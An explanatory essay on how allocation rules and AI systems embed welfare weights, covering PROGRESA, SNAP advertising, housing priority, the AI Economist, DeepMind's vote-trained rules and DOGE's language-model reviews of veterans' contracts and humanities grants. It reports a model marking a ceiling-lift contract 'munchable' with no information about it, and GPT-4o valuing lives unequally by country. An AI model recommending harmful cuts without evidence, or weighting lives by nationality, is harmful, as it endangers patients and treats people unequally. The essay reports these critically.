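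Later work has made such problems easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that can identify the least distorted of the study's three labels using data from about 1,000 patients. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic data to convert the cost score into a prediction of illness. The converted score had no detectable error overall, but it predicted too little illness for the sickest third of records and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. Better predictions for very sick people in general would address the effect of this over-representation but not the remaining gap.

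In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination in "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes risk prediction, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

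The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs rather than on what they predict. It would cover the algorithm from the 2019 study because it used age and sex. A model that predicted costs only from diagnoses and past bills could produce the same racial gap without triggering the duty.

In July 2026 HHS removed another protection, its Title VI ban on practices with a discriminatory effect. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. A hospital that chose a cost label for convenience would therefore probably not violate these regulations, however large the resulting disparity. HHS argued that the old provisions encouraged hospitals to balance patients by race to avoid trouble. That concern does not apply to the manufacturer's remedy, which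 changed the label and continued to exclude race. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit aged-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI.

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the models they buy. A rule finalised in December 2023 required developers of certified health software to tell users how a predictive tool should be used and what its known risks are, as Healthcare Dive reported. In October 2026, HHS published a rule under which developers will no longer have to make these disclosures or manage the risks of predictive tools from 28 December (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). When it proposed the change, the department said the disclosures had not proved useful in practice, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

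That may be true of long technical forms that few doctors read, but a hospital needs to know at least which label a model predicts. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that HHS itself said in June, after asking for views on AI, that the health sector wanted help evaluating AI tools. From the end of December, a hospital that wants to know whether a risk score predicts illness or spending may have to require that information in its contract with the developer.

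## Cash transfers and the values implied by who receives them

The officials who design an anti-poverty programme may never write down how much a gain to one family counts relative to a gain to another. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) work backwards from a programme's ranking of households to the welfare weights that would justify it. They apply their method to PROGRESA, which Mexico launched in 1997 to give cash to poor families.

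PROGRESA paid an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if families saw a doctor regularly, kept their children in school, or both. About 99 per cent of families met the conditions. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. They first classed each household as poor or not by its income per head, then used a statistical formula to approximate that classification from characteristics such as housing materials, occupation and language. Village meetings reviewed the resulting list and changed a few cases.

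### One ranking, several possible values

Officials with one grant left might give it to a household that earns 2,000 pesos a month rather than one that earns 4,000. Whether this choice shows a preference for the poor depends on how much each household would gain from the grant.

| A's gain | B's gain | Weights on A that fit the choice (B's weight = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Above 1 |
| 15 | 10 | Above 0.67 |
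| 30 | 10 | Above 0.33 |

In the second row, officials would choose A whether they weight everyone equally or count a gain to a poor household double. In the third row, even officials who favour the richer household could choose A.

More comparisons narrow the range of possible weights. Household C is as poor as A but would gain only 8. If the officials also rank C above B, a gain to a poor household must count more than 1.25 times as much as an equal gain to B. If they rank B above another equally poor household, which would gain 6, the multiple must be under 1.67.

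### Solving for the weights

Björkegren and colleagues do this with thousands of households and several outcomes at once. They write the value of giving household i a grant as

value = w_i × (a + Σ b_j × gain_ij)

Here w_i is household i's welfare weight, gain_ij is the grant's effect on outcome j for that household, b_j is the weight on that outcome, and a is the value of providing the grant regardless of its measured effects.

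The first step is to estimate the gains. PROGRESA's administrators randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to join in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000, so the researchers could compare similar households with and without grants. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 per cent and cut young children's illness by about a sixth of a day a month, but had almost no effect on school attendance. Consumption rose considerably more in indigenous households.

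The second step compares these predicted gains with the actual ranking of 7,767 households. A computer then searches for the values of w, a and b that make the ranking most likely. The search allows for some error because no set of weights fits every comparison.

The calculation also needs characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much its gain should count. For these, the researchers use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without such details, an analyst could attribute the whole ranking to a preference for certain kinds of household rather than to the effects of the grants.

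### Indigenous households

If every household had gained the same amount, PROGRESA's ranking would imply that a gain to an indigenous household counted 1.8 times as much as the same gain to an otherwise similar non-indigenous household. After the researchers account for the larger gains of indigenous households, the multiple falls to 0.84. The higher ranking of indigenous households therefore doesn't imply that their gains counted for more, and they may have counted for less.

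The table shows the published estimates converted into multiples, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. It also covers a revised score from 2003 and a survey of Mexican residents.

| Weight relative to an otherwise similar household | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 (0.80–0.96) | 1.06 (1.01–1.22) | 1.07 (1.06–1.07) |
| Half the income | 1.14 (1.10–1.18) | 1.05 (1.03–1.08) | 1.05 (0.91–1.21) |
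| One more member | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) | 1.09 (1.08–1.10) | 1.02 (0.98–1.05) |
| Head finished middle school | 0.48 (0.39–0.61) | 0.66 (0.56–0.74) | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |

The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret because families choose how to spend a grant. These weights measure how much more the ranking favours an outcome than the families' own choices do. The weight on consumption is clearly positive, which the researchers call paternalism. The interval for child illness is very wide. At one end, preventing a day of illness adds about half as much value as the grant itself, and at the other it subtracts about as much. Official documents named children's health as a goal, but the data cannot show whether the ranking gave it any extra weight.

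The survey covered 429 people from an online panel. One question offered 600 pesos per person to a household headed by a man, or a different amount to a similar household headed by a woman. The amount at which a respondent switched showed the weight they gave one household relative to the other. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, treats the residents' mild preference for indigenous households as a mismatch that officials could correct. But the respondents were computer users answering about 25 years after the programme began. The interval for the income estimate is also too wide to confirm that they favoured poorer households.

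Adopting the residents' weights would have changed average results only slightly. Predicted consumption would have risen by 1.4 per cent, and children would have missed slightly less school. By contrast, a programme designed only to improve school attendance would have given priority to smaller and richer households.

### Values or mistakes

The implied weights may not reflect what PROGRESA's designers wanted. They built a formula to predict which households were poor, before anyone had measured the grants' effects. If the designers expected indigenous families to gain no more than others, they may have meant to favour those families. Björkegren and colleagues accept that mistaken beliefs can produce misleading weights, and suggest that officials who dislike the result could change the score.

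Politics can also mislead the analyst. If officials favour one ethnic group and the analyst leaves ethnicity out of the model, the method may attribute the favouritism to income. A ranking that several parties negotiated may imply weights that none of them would defend.

The result for indigenous households also depends on modelling choices. The main analysis measures consumption in logarithms, so a 10 per cent rise counts the same for every family before the welfare weights apply. The implied weight on indigenous households is above 1 if consumption is measured in pesos, or if the analyst knows only who was eligible and not the full ranking. Knowing only who was eligible also makes the estimate much less precise. In an earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), this made the standard error on the indigenous weight over 14 times as large as with the full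 ranking.

In both alternative analyses, the weight is still smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but only weakly supports the claim that the programme undervalued those households. Even this would be hard to establish for most programmes, because nobody has randomly delayed the benefit for some people and measured the difference.

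### Food assistance and Spanish speakers

Another way to find welfare weights is to ask people about a specific choice. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, did this for GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. GetCalFresh was spending about $400 a day on Google advertisements in San Diego, and experiments in 2020 showed that recruiting an applicant cost more through Spanish advertisements than through English ones.

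The first, second and last rows below use the researchers' figures for one bidding method. The third row is interpolated from those figures. It shows the budget at which 23 per cent of applicants speak Spanish, the same as the share of San Diego's poor adults who mainly speak Spanish at home.

| Budget spent on English ads | English-speaking applicants a day | Spanish-speaking applicants a day | Total |
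|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 80% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 58% | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| 0% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

An advertiser that maximises total applications spends everything on English advertisements. Gaining one more Spanish-speaking applicant means losing 2.9 English-speaking ones. Someone who gave Spanish speakers a fixed weight below 2.9 relative to English speakers would choose the first row, and someone who gave them a higher weight would choose the last. Many of the 1,532 survey respondents preferred a row in between, so no fixed weight describes their answers. They seem to have cared about the balance between the groups as well as the number of applicants in each.

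Only 27 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans preferred the option with the most applicants. The figures were nearly the same, at 26 and 46 per cent, among other respondents who saw a version in which Spanish speakers cost about half as much to reach. People weighing the cost carefully should have responded more to such a large change. The researchers had also told everyone that 23 per cent of poor adults spoke Spanish, which may have made a proportional share look like the correct answer.

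The result reversed when Koenecke and colleagues asked whether to recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers. Most people in both parties chose the English speakers. The researchers argue that this question does not reflect the real decision, which affects large numbers of people in both groups. Respondents also had to give up more English speakers for each Spanish speaker, as many as six in one version, compared with 2.9 in the table.

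Britons' answers about well-being show a similar problem. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a ten-point scale. The median respondent considered a rise from 9 to 10 about half as valuable as a rise from 2 to 3. Estimated inequality aversion was slightly below zero among people who said the questions made no sense to them, and about 0.6 among those who understood them completely. A separate study that used gambles found much stronger aversion.

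After the research, GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget so that Spanish speakers' share of applicants would roughly match their share of the poor. The survey was not available in Spanish and did not specifically recruit SNAP recipients, even though they are the people the budget affects. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe propose letting recipients state how much they care about inequality as well as what they want for themselves. In their model, the resulting loss in total utility grows at most in proportion to inequality aversion, however many people take part. But one person's loss can grow with the number of participants, so someone may lose a lot even when the average loss is small.

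### How scarcity changes a priority rule

A rule can produce very different disparities when the budget shrinks, even if nobody changes the weights. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares a strict ranking, which serves the top category first, with a rule that reserves a share of places for each category.

Suppose two groups each have 100 people who need housing. In group X, 50 people have high needs, compared with 10 in group Y. Everyone with the same level of need has the same chance of getting housing.

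| Rule and number of places | Group X housed | Group Y housed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 130 places | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 1.4 |
| Strict ranking, 30 places | 25% | 5% | 20 points | 5.0 |
| 70% of places for high needs, 30 places | 21% | 9% | 11 points | 2.2 |

With a strict ranking, cutting the number of places from 130 to 30 leaves the gap at 20 percentage points, but members of X go from 1.4 times as likely to get housing to five times as likely. An official who monitors only the gap would notice no change. Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for help may be more aware of the ratio.

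The paper's own example uses shelter data from a large North American city and assumes that families have priority over single adults. When there is housing for 5 per cent of people in shelters, refugees are 26 per cent more likely than others to get it under a strict ranking, because a larger share of them are in families. If 70 per cent of places go to families and 30 per cent to single adults, refugees are 13 per cent more likely to get housing.

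Reserving places narrows the disparity, but in the table's last row, 9 people with lower needs get housing while 39 with high needs go without. Whether that is fairer depends on how well the categories measure need. If they measure it well, a large ratio between X and Y may be a reasonable result of helping the neediest first.

### Whether inequality aversion should depend on circumstances

Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first but, in a disaster, switch to those most likely to survive. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) study welfare rules that change in this way and show that a simple switch can lead to contradictions.

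One ventilator is available for two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 20 and 50 per cent. It multiplies either patient's chance by 1.6. Giving it to the stronger patient produces chances of 20 and 80 per cent, an average of 50. Giving it to the weaker patient produces chances of 32 and 50 per cent, which lowers the average to 41 but gives the worse-off patient a better chance of survival.

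A hospital might decide to maximise average survival in a crisis, defined as welfare below 40 per cent, and otherwise to protect the worse-off patient. If it maximises the average, it measures welfare as the average, which is 50 per cent, so there is no crisis and it should protect the worse-off patient instead. If it protects that patient, it measures welfare as that patient's chance of survival, which is 32 per cent, so there is a crisis and it should maximise the average.

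Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by blending the two rules and requiring the blend to match the level of welfare it produces. In their simplest version,

welfare = average / (1 + average − lowest)

For these patients, the formula gives 0.385 if the stronger one gets the ventilator and 0.376 if the weaker one does, so the stronger one gets it. If both patients' initial chances were a quarter higher, at 25 and 62.5 per cent, the figures would be 0.455 and 0.461, and the weaker patient would get it.

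The opposite pattern is also defensible. Echenique and colleagues describe governments that responded to crises by moving education money towards vulnerable pupils, and their mathematics also covers that case. If inequality aversion can rise or fall, weights inferred from a cash programme in an ordinary year may not show what its designers would want in a recession.

### Choosing the budget, the data and the size of the grant

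PROGRESA's implied weights come from how it ranked households. Policymakers also decided how much to spend on finding poor households, how many to help and how much to give each one. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, study these decisions together by simulating a cash programme with survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. In the simulation, collecting data on a household costs $13 and a grant costs $100, both adjusted for price differences.

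A programme that aims to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible should expand data collection and the number of grants together as its budget grows. Under this aim, reaching a household just below the line counts as much as reaching a destitute one, so distinguishing between them does not improve the result.

The advice changes when the objective gives more weight to poorer households. In the researchers' formula, an extra dollar counts eight times as much for a household with half the consumption, equivalent to an inequality aversion of 3. Much of the initial budget should then be spent on data, because mistaking a destitute household for a moderately poor one is now a more serious error. If data coverage stays at 20 per cent and the grant size can vary, a small budget should fund large grants to a few households, and a bigger one should fund smaller grants to many.

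### Queues and lotteries

Some programmes don't score applicants and instead serve them in the order they apply. This treats an earlier request as a stronger claim and ignores both need and expected gain. The rule is easy to check and leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it disadvantages people who hear about the programme late, work long hours or cannot travel.

Waiting in line is what economists call an ordeal, a demand on time or effort that may discourage people who need help less. *Screening Out the Needy* (2026) examines another ordeal, the work requirements in SNAP, the US food assistance program. A July 2025 law expanded these requirements, and the Congressional Budget Office projects that 2.4 million fewer people will receive benefits in an average month over the next decade as a result. The paper points out that some people may find it impossible to meet or document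 the requirements, so the fact that they leave the program is poor evidence that they had little need for the food. The same is true of people who miss out on help because they cannot wait in line.

A lottery can give everybody the same chance or give people with stronger claims a better one. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends the weighted version, drawing on the philosopher John Broome. In Broome's view, a person with a fairness-based claim to a good still has that claim when somebody else's is slightly stronger. A chance of getting the good partly satisfies the weaker claim, whereas a strict ranking gives the person who holds it nothing.

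If two applicants for one place score 90 and 80, a lottery weighted in proportion to their scores gives them chances of 53 and 47 per cent. If three programmes use the same scores to choose between them, a strict ranking rejects the lower-scoring applicant all three times, while separate lotteries have only a 15 per cent chance of doing so. Jain and colleagues add that scores are uncertain, so a ten-point difference may reflect a gap in the data rather than a real difference in need.

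If the difference in scores is real, though, the lottery often leaves the needier person without help. The odds also depend on the scale. Adding 100 points to both scores would make the odds almost equal, although neither person's situation has changed. Moon and Guha observe that lotteries and queues are arguably stronger on procedural fairness, but that people may find them unacceptable when some applicants have much more acute needs.

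A lottery can also help researchers measure what a programme achieves. PROGRESA's administrators chose at random which villages would start early, so each village had the same chance of avoiding a two-year wait. If they had started with the poorest villages, Björkegren and colleagues would have had no similar villages for comparison, and could not have measured as reliably how much more indigenous households gained than other households.

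## AI systems that design or make allocations

Some AI systems design the rule for sharing out a good, and others judge individual cases. The people responsible can express their values in a formula for the system to maximise, a vote that it tries to win, or written instructions. Where the instructions leave something open, the result depends on tendencies the system acquired in training.

### A tax policy trained on equality times output

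Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a simulated government to set income tax. In their main simulation, four or ten artificial agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins, and the more skilled earn more per house. The government sets a rate for each of seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally. Both sides learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agents' reward is their own coins, with an allowance for effort, and the government's reward in one version is

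welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where G is the Gini coefficient and N is the number of agents. Equality is 0 if one agent has all the coins and 1 if all agents have the same number.

Multiplying equality by output determines how much output the government would give up for more equality. Equality of 0.4 with 1,000 coins scores 400, and so does equality of 0.5 with 800 coins, so the government would give up a fifth of output to raise equality from 0.4 to 0.5. To raise it from 0.8 to 0.9, the government would give up only a ninth.

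The product can also be written as a weighted sum of everyone's coins. With four agents whose order stays the same, an extra coin counts as 2 for the poorest, 1.33 for the next, 0.67 for the third and nothing for the richest. The government therefore values the richest agent's earnings only for what it can redistribute, which is not obvious from a formula that includes "productivity". The weights depend only on rank, so a coin for the poorest agent counts as 2 whether that agent is destitute or just behind the others. Atkinson's weights depend on the incomes themselves.

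In the simplest four-agent world, the trained policy scored over 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Zheng and colleagues also tried a second objective, the sum of the agents' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of income, and the trained policy beat the Saez tax by 8 per cent. But the ranking of the two existing taxes depended on the objective. The Saez tax always did better than a simplified US federal schedule on weighted utility, and often did worse on equality times productivity.

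The simulation differs greatly from a real economy, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying its results to one. The trained policy taxed middle incomes at higher rates than low or high incomes, and the researchers could not explain its tax schedules intuitively. A finance minister could defend the policy's objective in public but would struggle to explain to a taxpayer why one bracket has a higher rate than the next.

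Later work replaced the artificial agents with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues gave the models playing taxpayers backgrounds based on US census statistics. A language model acting as planner found taxes that produced more total welfare than the Saez formula. More realistic simulated taxpayers may improve predictions of how people respond to a tax, but someone still has to choose what the planner should maximise.

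### Algorithms that accept any welfare function

Computer scientists can also let the user choose the objective. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) presents an algorithm for repeatedly allocating a limited number of places among the same people, such as weekly tutoring slots in a school. The user supplies a social welfare function, and the algorithm tries to set each person's chance of getting a place so as to maximise it.

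Suppose there is one slot a week for two pupils. A session would raise Ana's marks by 8 points and Ben's by 2.

| Welfare function | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Expected gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 100% | 0% | 8 and 0 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 50% | 4 and 1 | 5 |
| Maximin | 20% | 80% | 1.6 and 1.6 | 3.2 |

All three rows are optimal. They correspond to inequality aversions of 0, 1 and infinity in Atkinson's formula, which is one of three families of functions the paper covers. Another family weights people by rank and includes equality times productivity.

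The school doesn't know the figures of 8 and 2 at first, so the algorithm learns them from results. Each week it assumes that every pupil benefits by the largest amount the evidence so far allows, so pupils it has rarely selected also get a chance. The total shortfall from the best allocation grows roughly with the square root of the number of weeks, so quadrupling the number of weeks roughly halves the average weekly shortfall.

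This guarantee covers a wide range of welfare functions, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. It excludes some functions, such as those in which welfare can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. A user who would make the better-off worse off purely for the sake of equality therefore cannot use the guarantee.

Counting a person's utility without a place as zero is also a value choice, because it measures what pupils gain and ignores how well they were already doing. If Ben were top of the class, maximin would still give him four-fifths of the sessions. A school that cares about need would have to weight each pupil separately. Pardeshi and colleagues say that these settings encode normative judgements and call for involving the people affected in choosing them.

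### A redistribution rule trained on votes

Researchers at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare function by training a system to win votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a game in which four players each receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player starts each round with 10 coins and the others with the same number or fewer.

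The table shows three familiar rules in a round where the players contribute 8 coins, which become 12.8.

| Coins received | Contributed | Equal split | In proportion to contribution | In proportion to share of own coins contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how thousands of people had played. They based their model of voting on earlier experiments, in which people tended to vote for whichever rule had paid them more relative to the coins they received. They then used reinforcement learning to search for a rule that would win as many of these simulated votes as possible. New groups played for real money under the trained rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use again.

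The trained rule won 66 per cent of votes against the equal split, 61 per cent against payment by contribution and 54.5 per cent against payment by share contributed. It also won 63 per cent against human referees, whom the researchers had trained and paid for each vote they won. The trained rule resembles the rule in the last column of the table, but returns almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. In the most unequal games, where three players had only 2 coins each, it did no better than that rule.

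A vote records which rule people prefer but not how much they would gain or lose. A rule that gives three players one more coin each and takes ten from the fourth could win by three votes to one, though the group as a whole loses seven coins.

Something similar happened when the researchers trained another rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. It paid mainly the three poorer players. In games with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and 57 per cent of participants preferred the original rule. The original rule protected the rich player because the others needed that player's contributions. This reason for protection doesn't extend to a patient with a rare disease who needs an expensive drug, because the patient has nothing comparable to withhold.

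Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, but somebody would have to decide how strong to make it. They also argue that their method frees researchers from choosing an objective. It spared them from choosing a level of inequality aversion, but they still decided who could vote (people recruited online in Britain and the United States) and that every vote would count equally.

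DeepMind faced the same choice when it applied the idea to language models. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write statements that a group with differing opinions would endorse. They predicted how much each member would like a statement, then had to choose a social welfare function to combine the predictions. When they secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. In a larger study in 2024, Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

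### Instructions for cutting veterans' contracts

An official can now write a policy in ordinary English and have a language model apply it to thousands of cases. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, did this for contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the department had about 76,000. Lavingia, who had no background in health care or government, finished a first version of the code on his second day. ProPublica, a news organisation, later obtained the code.

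The program labelled dispensable contracts "munchable". Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the program's prompt from ProPublica's analysis. The prompt ranked services by distance from the patient, with bedside nursing at level 0 and consultants whose work staff could not do at level 1. Services at both levels were to be kept. Services were munchable if they were "multiple layers removed from veterans care", if employees could easily take over the work, or if they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

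The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. It had no information about which services the law required or how the department's hospitals worked. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

Other mistakes came from the instructions. The model flagged internet services for the department's offices because those services were several layers removed from clinical care, which is a fair reading of the prompt. A newer model would probably read the dollar figures correctly, but it could still recommend cutting internet service under the same definition. More accurate predictions of medical spending failed to identify the sickest patients for a similar reason.

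The prompt also affected how the model classified contracts it had no information about. In one case, the model wrote "not found" in every field but still marked the contract as munchable because there was no evidence of direct clinical support. ProPublica found that the contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The corrections that DOGE staff added to the prompt all dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

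How to treat missing evidence is a value choice, because it depends on which mistake is worse. If wrongly cancelling a contract does k times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, an official should cancel only when the chance that the contract is dispensable exceeds k/(k + 1). If k is 9, the official would need to be more than 90 per cent sure. The prompt contained no such figure, and the model recommended cancelling the lift contract without information about what it was for.

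The department called the review a "commonsense precedent". It said its own contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that it would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. Lavingia said that staff had corrected the errors in contract values, that no contract ended without human review, and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output.

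Human review works as a safeguard if reviewers have the time and information to disagree. But staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract. Justifications were limited to 255 characters each, according to an email sent before Lavingia's analysis. Many staff also couldn't tell who made the final decision.

Nobody outside the department knows how much difference the tool made. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. It later reported that Democratic Senate staff had counted 655 cancellations in all. But The Hospitalist notes that the department had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started work, so the total doesn't measure the tool's effect.

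### Who is responsible for an undefined word

DOGE used an even shorter instruction to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that two staff members asked ChatGPT about each grant, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, and did not define DEI. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that they admitted they had not examined the applications themselves.

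The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and the question did not cover a project's merits, so a brilliant history and a poor one would get the same answer if both touched on the subject. One of the projects labelled as DEI was an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes this as the largest mass termination in the agency's history. The judge ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (WTOP News, 2026) quotes the judge's reply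 that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". By this reasoning, officials who leave a word undefined are still responsible for how a model interprets it.

### What language models choose by default

Several studies have tried to measure the dispositions that fill such gaps. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hosseini and Khanna asked models including GPT-4o to divide goods among people who valued them differently, and compared the answers with those of human participants. The models' divisions did not match people's preferences, and the models failed to use available money to reduce inequality. Some models did much better when they could pick from a list of possible divisions instead of producing their own, so part of the problem may have been difficulty working out a fair division rather than a weak disposition toward fairness.

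*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, looked at lives. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and estimated a utility for each outcome from the answers. For each country they then fitted a curve to the number of lives N:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between lives in two countries is the number of lives in one that gives the same utility as one life in the other. For GPT-4o, the rate is about ten American lives to one Japanese life.

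The logarithm can turn a modest difference in utility into a large exchange rate. Suppose doubling the number of lives adds 0.3 to utility. If one country's curve is 1 point higher than another's, it takes more than three doublings to make up the difference, which gives a rate of about ten to one. The curve also treats saving 200 people instead of 100 as the same improvement as saving two instead of one, which few people would accept as policy.

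Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised a more basic objection in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that small changes in a question's format could shift the values models appeared to express. When they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer instead of forcing it to choose between lives, it usually gave one. A consistent pattern of choices may have more than one explanation, as with the weights inferred from Mexico's ranking of poor households.

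A system that must allocate one liver between two patients cannot give a neutral answer, though, so forced choices still matter. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and its exchange rates may not apply to the models that agencies use now. An agency could test its own system by running the same cases with the options reversed, the instructions reworded, and irrelevant details such as nationality changed. If the recommendations change, the written instructions have not settled who should get priority.
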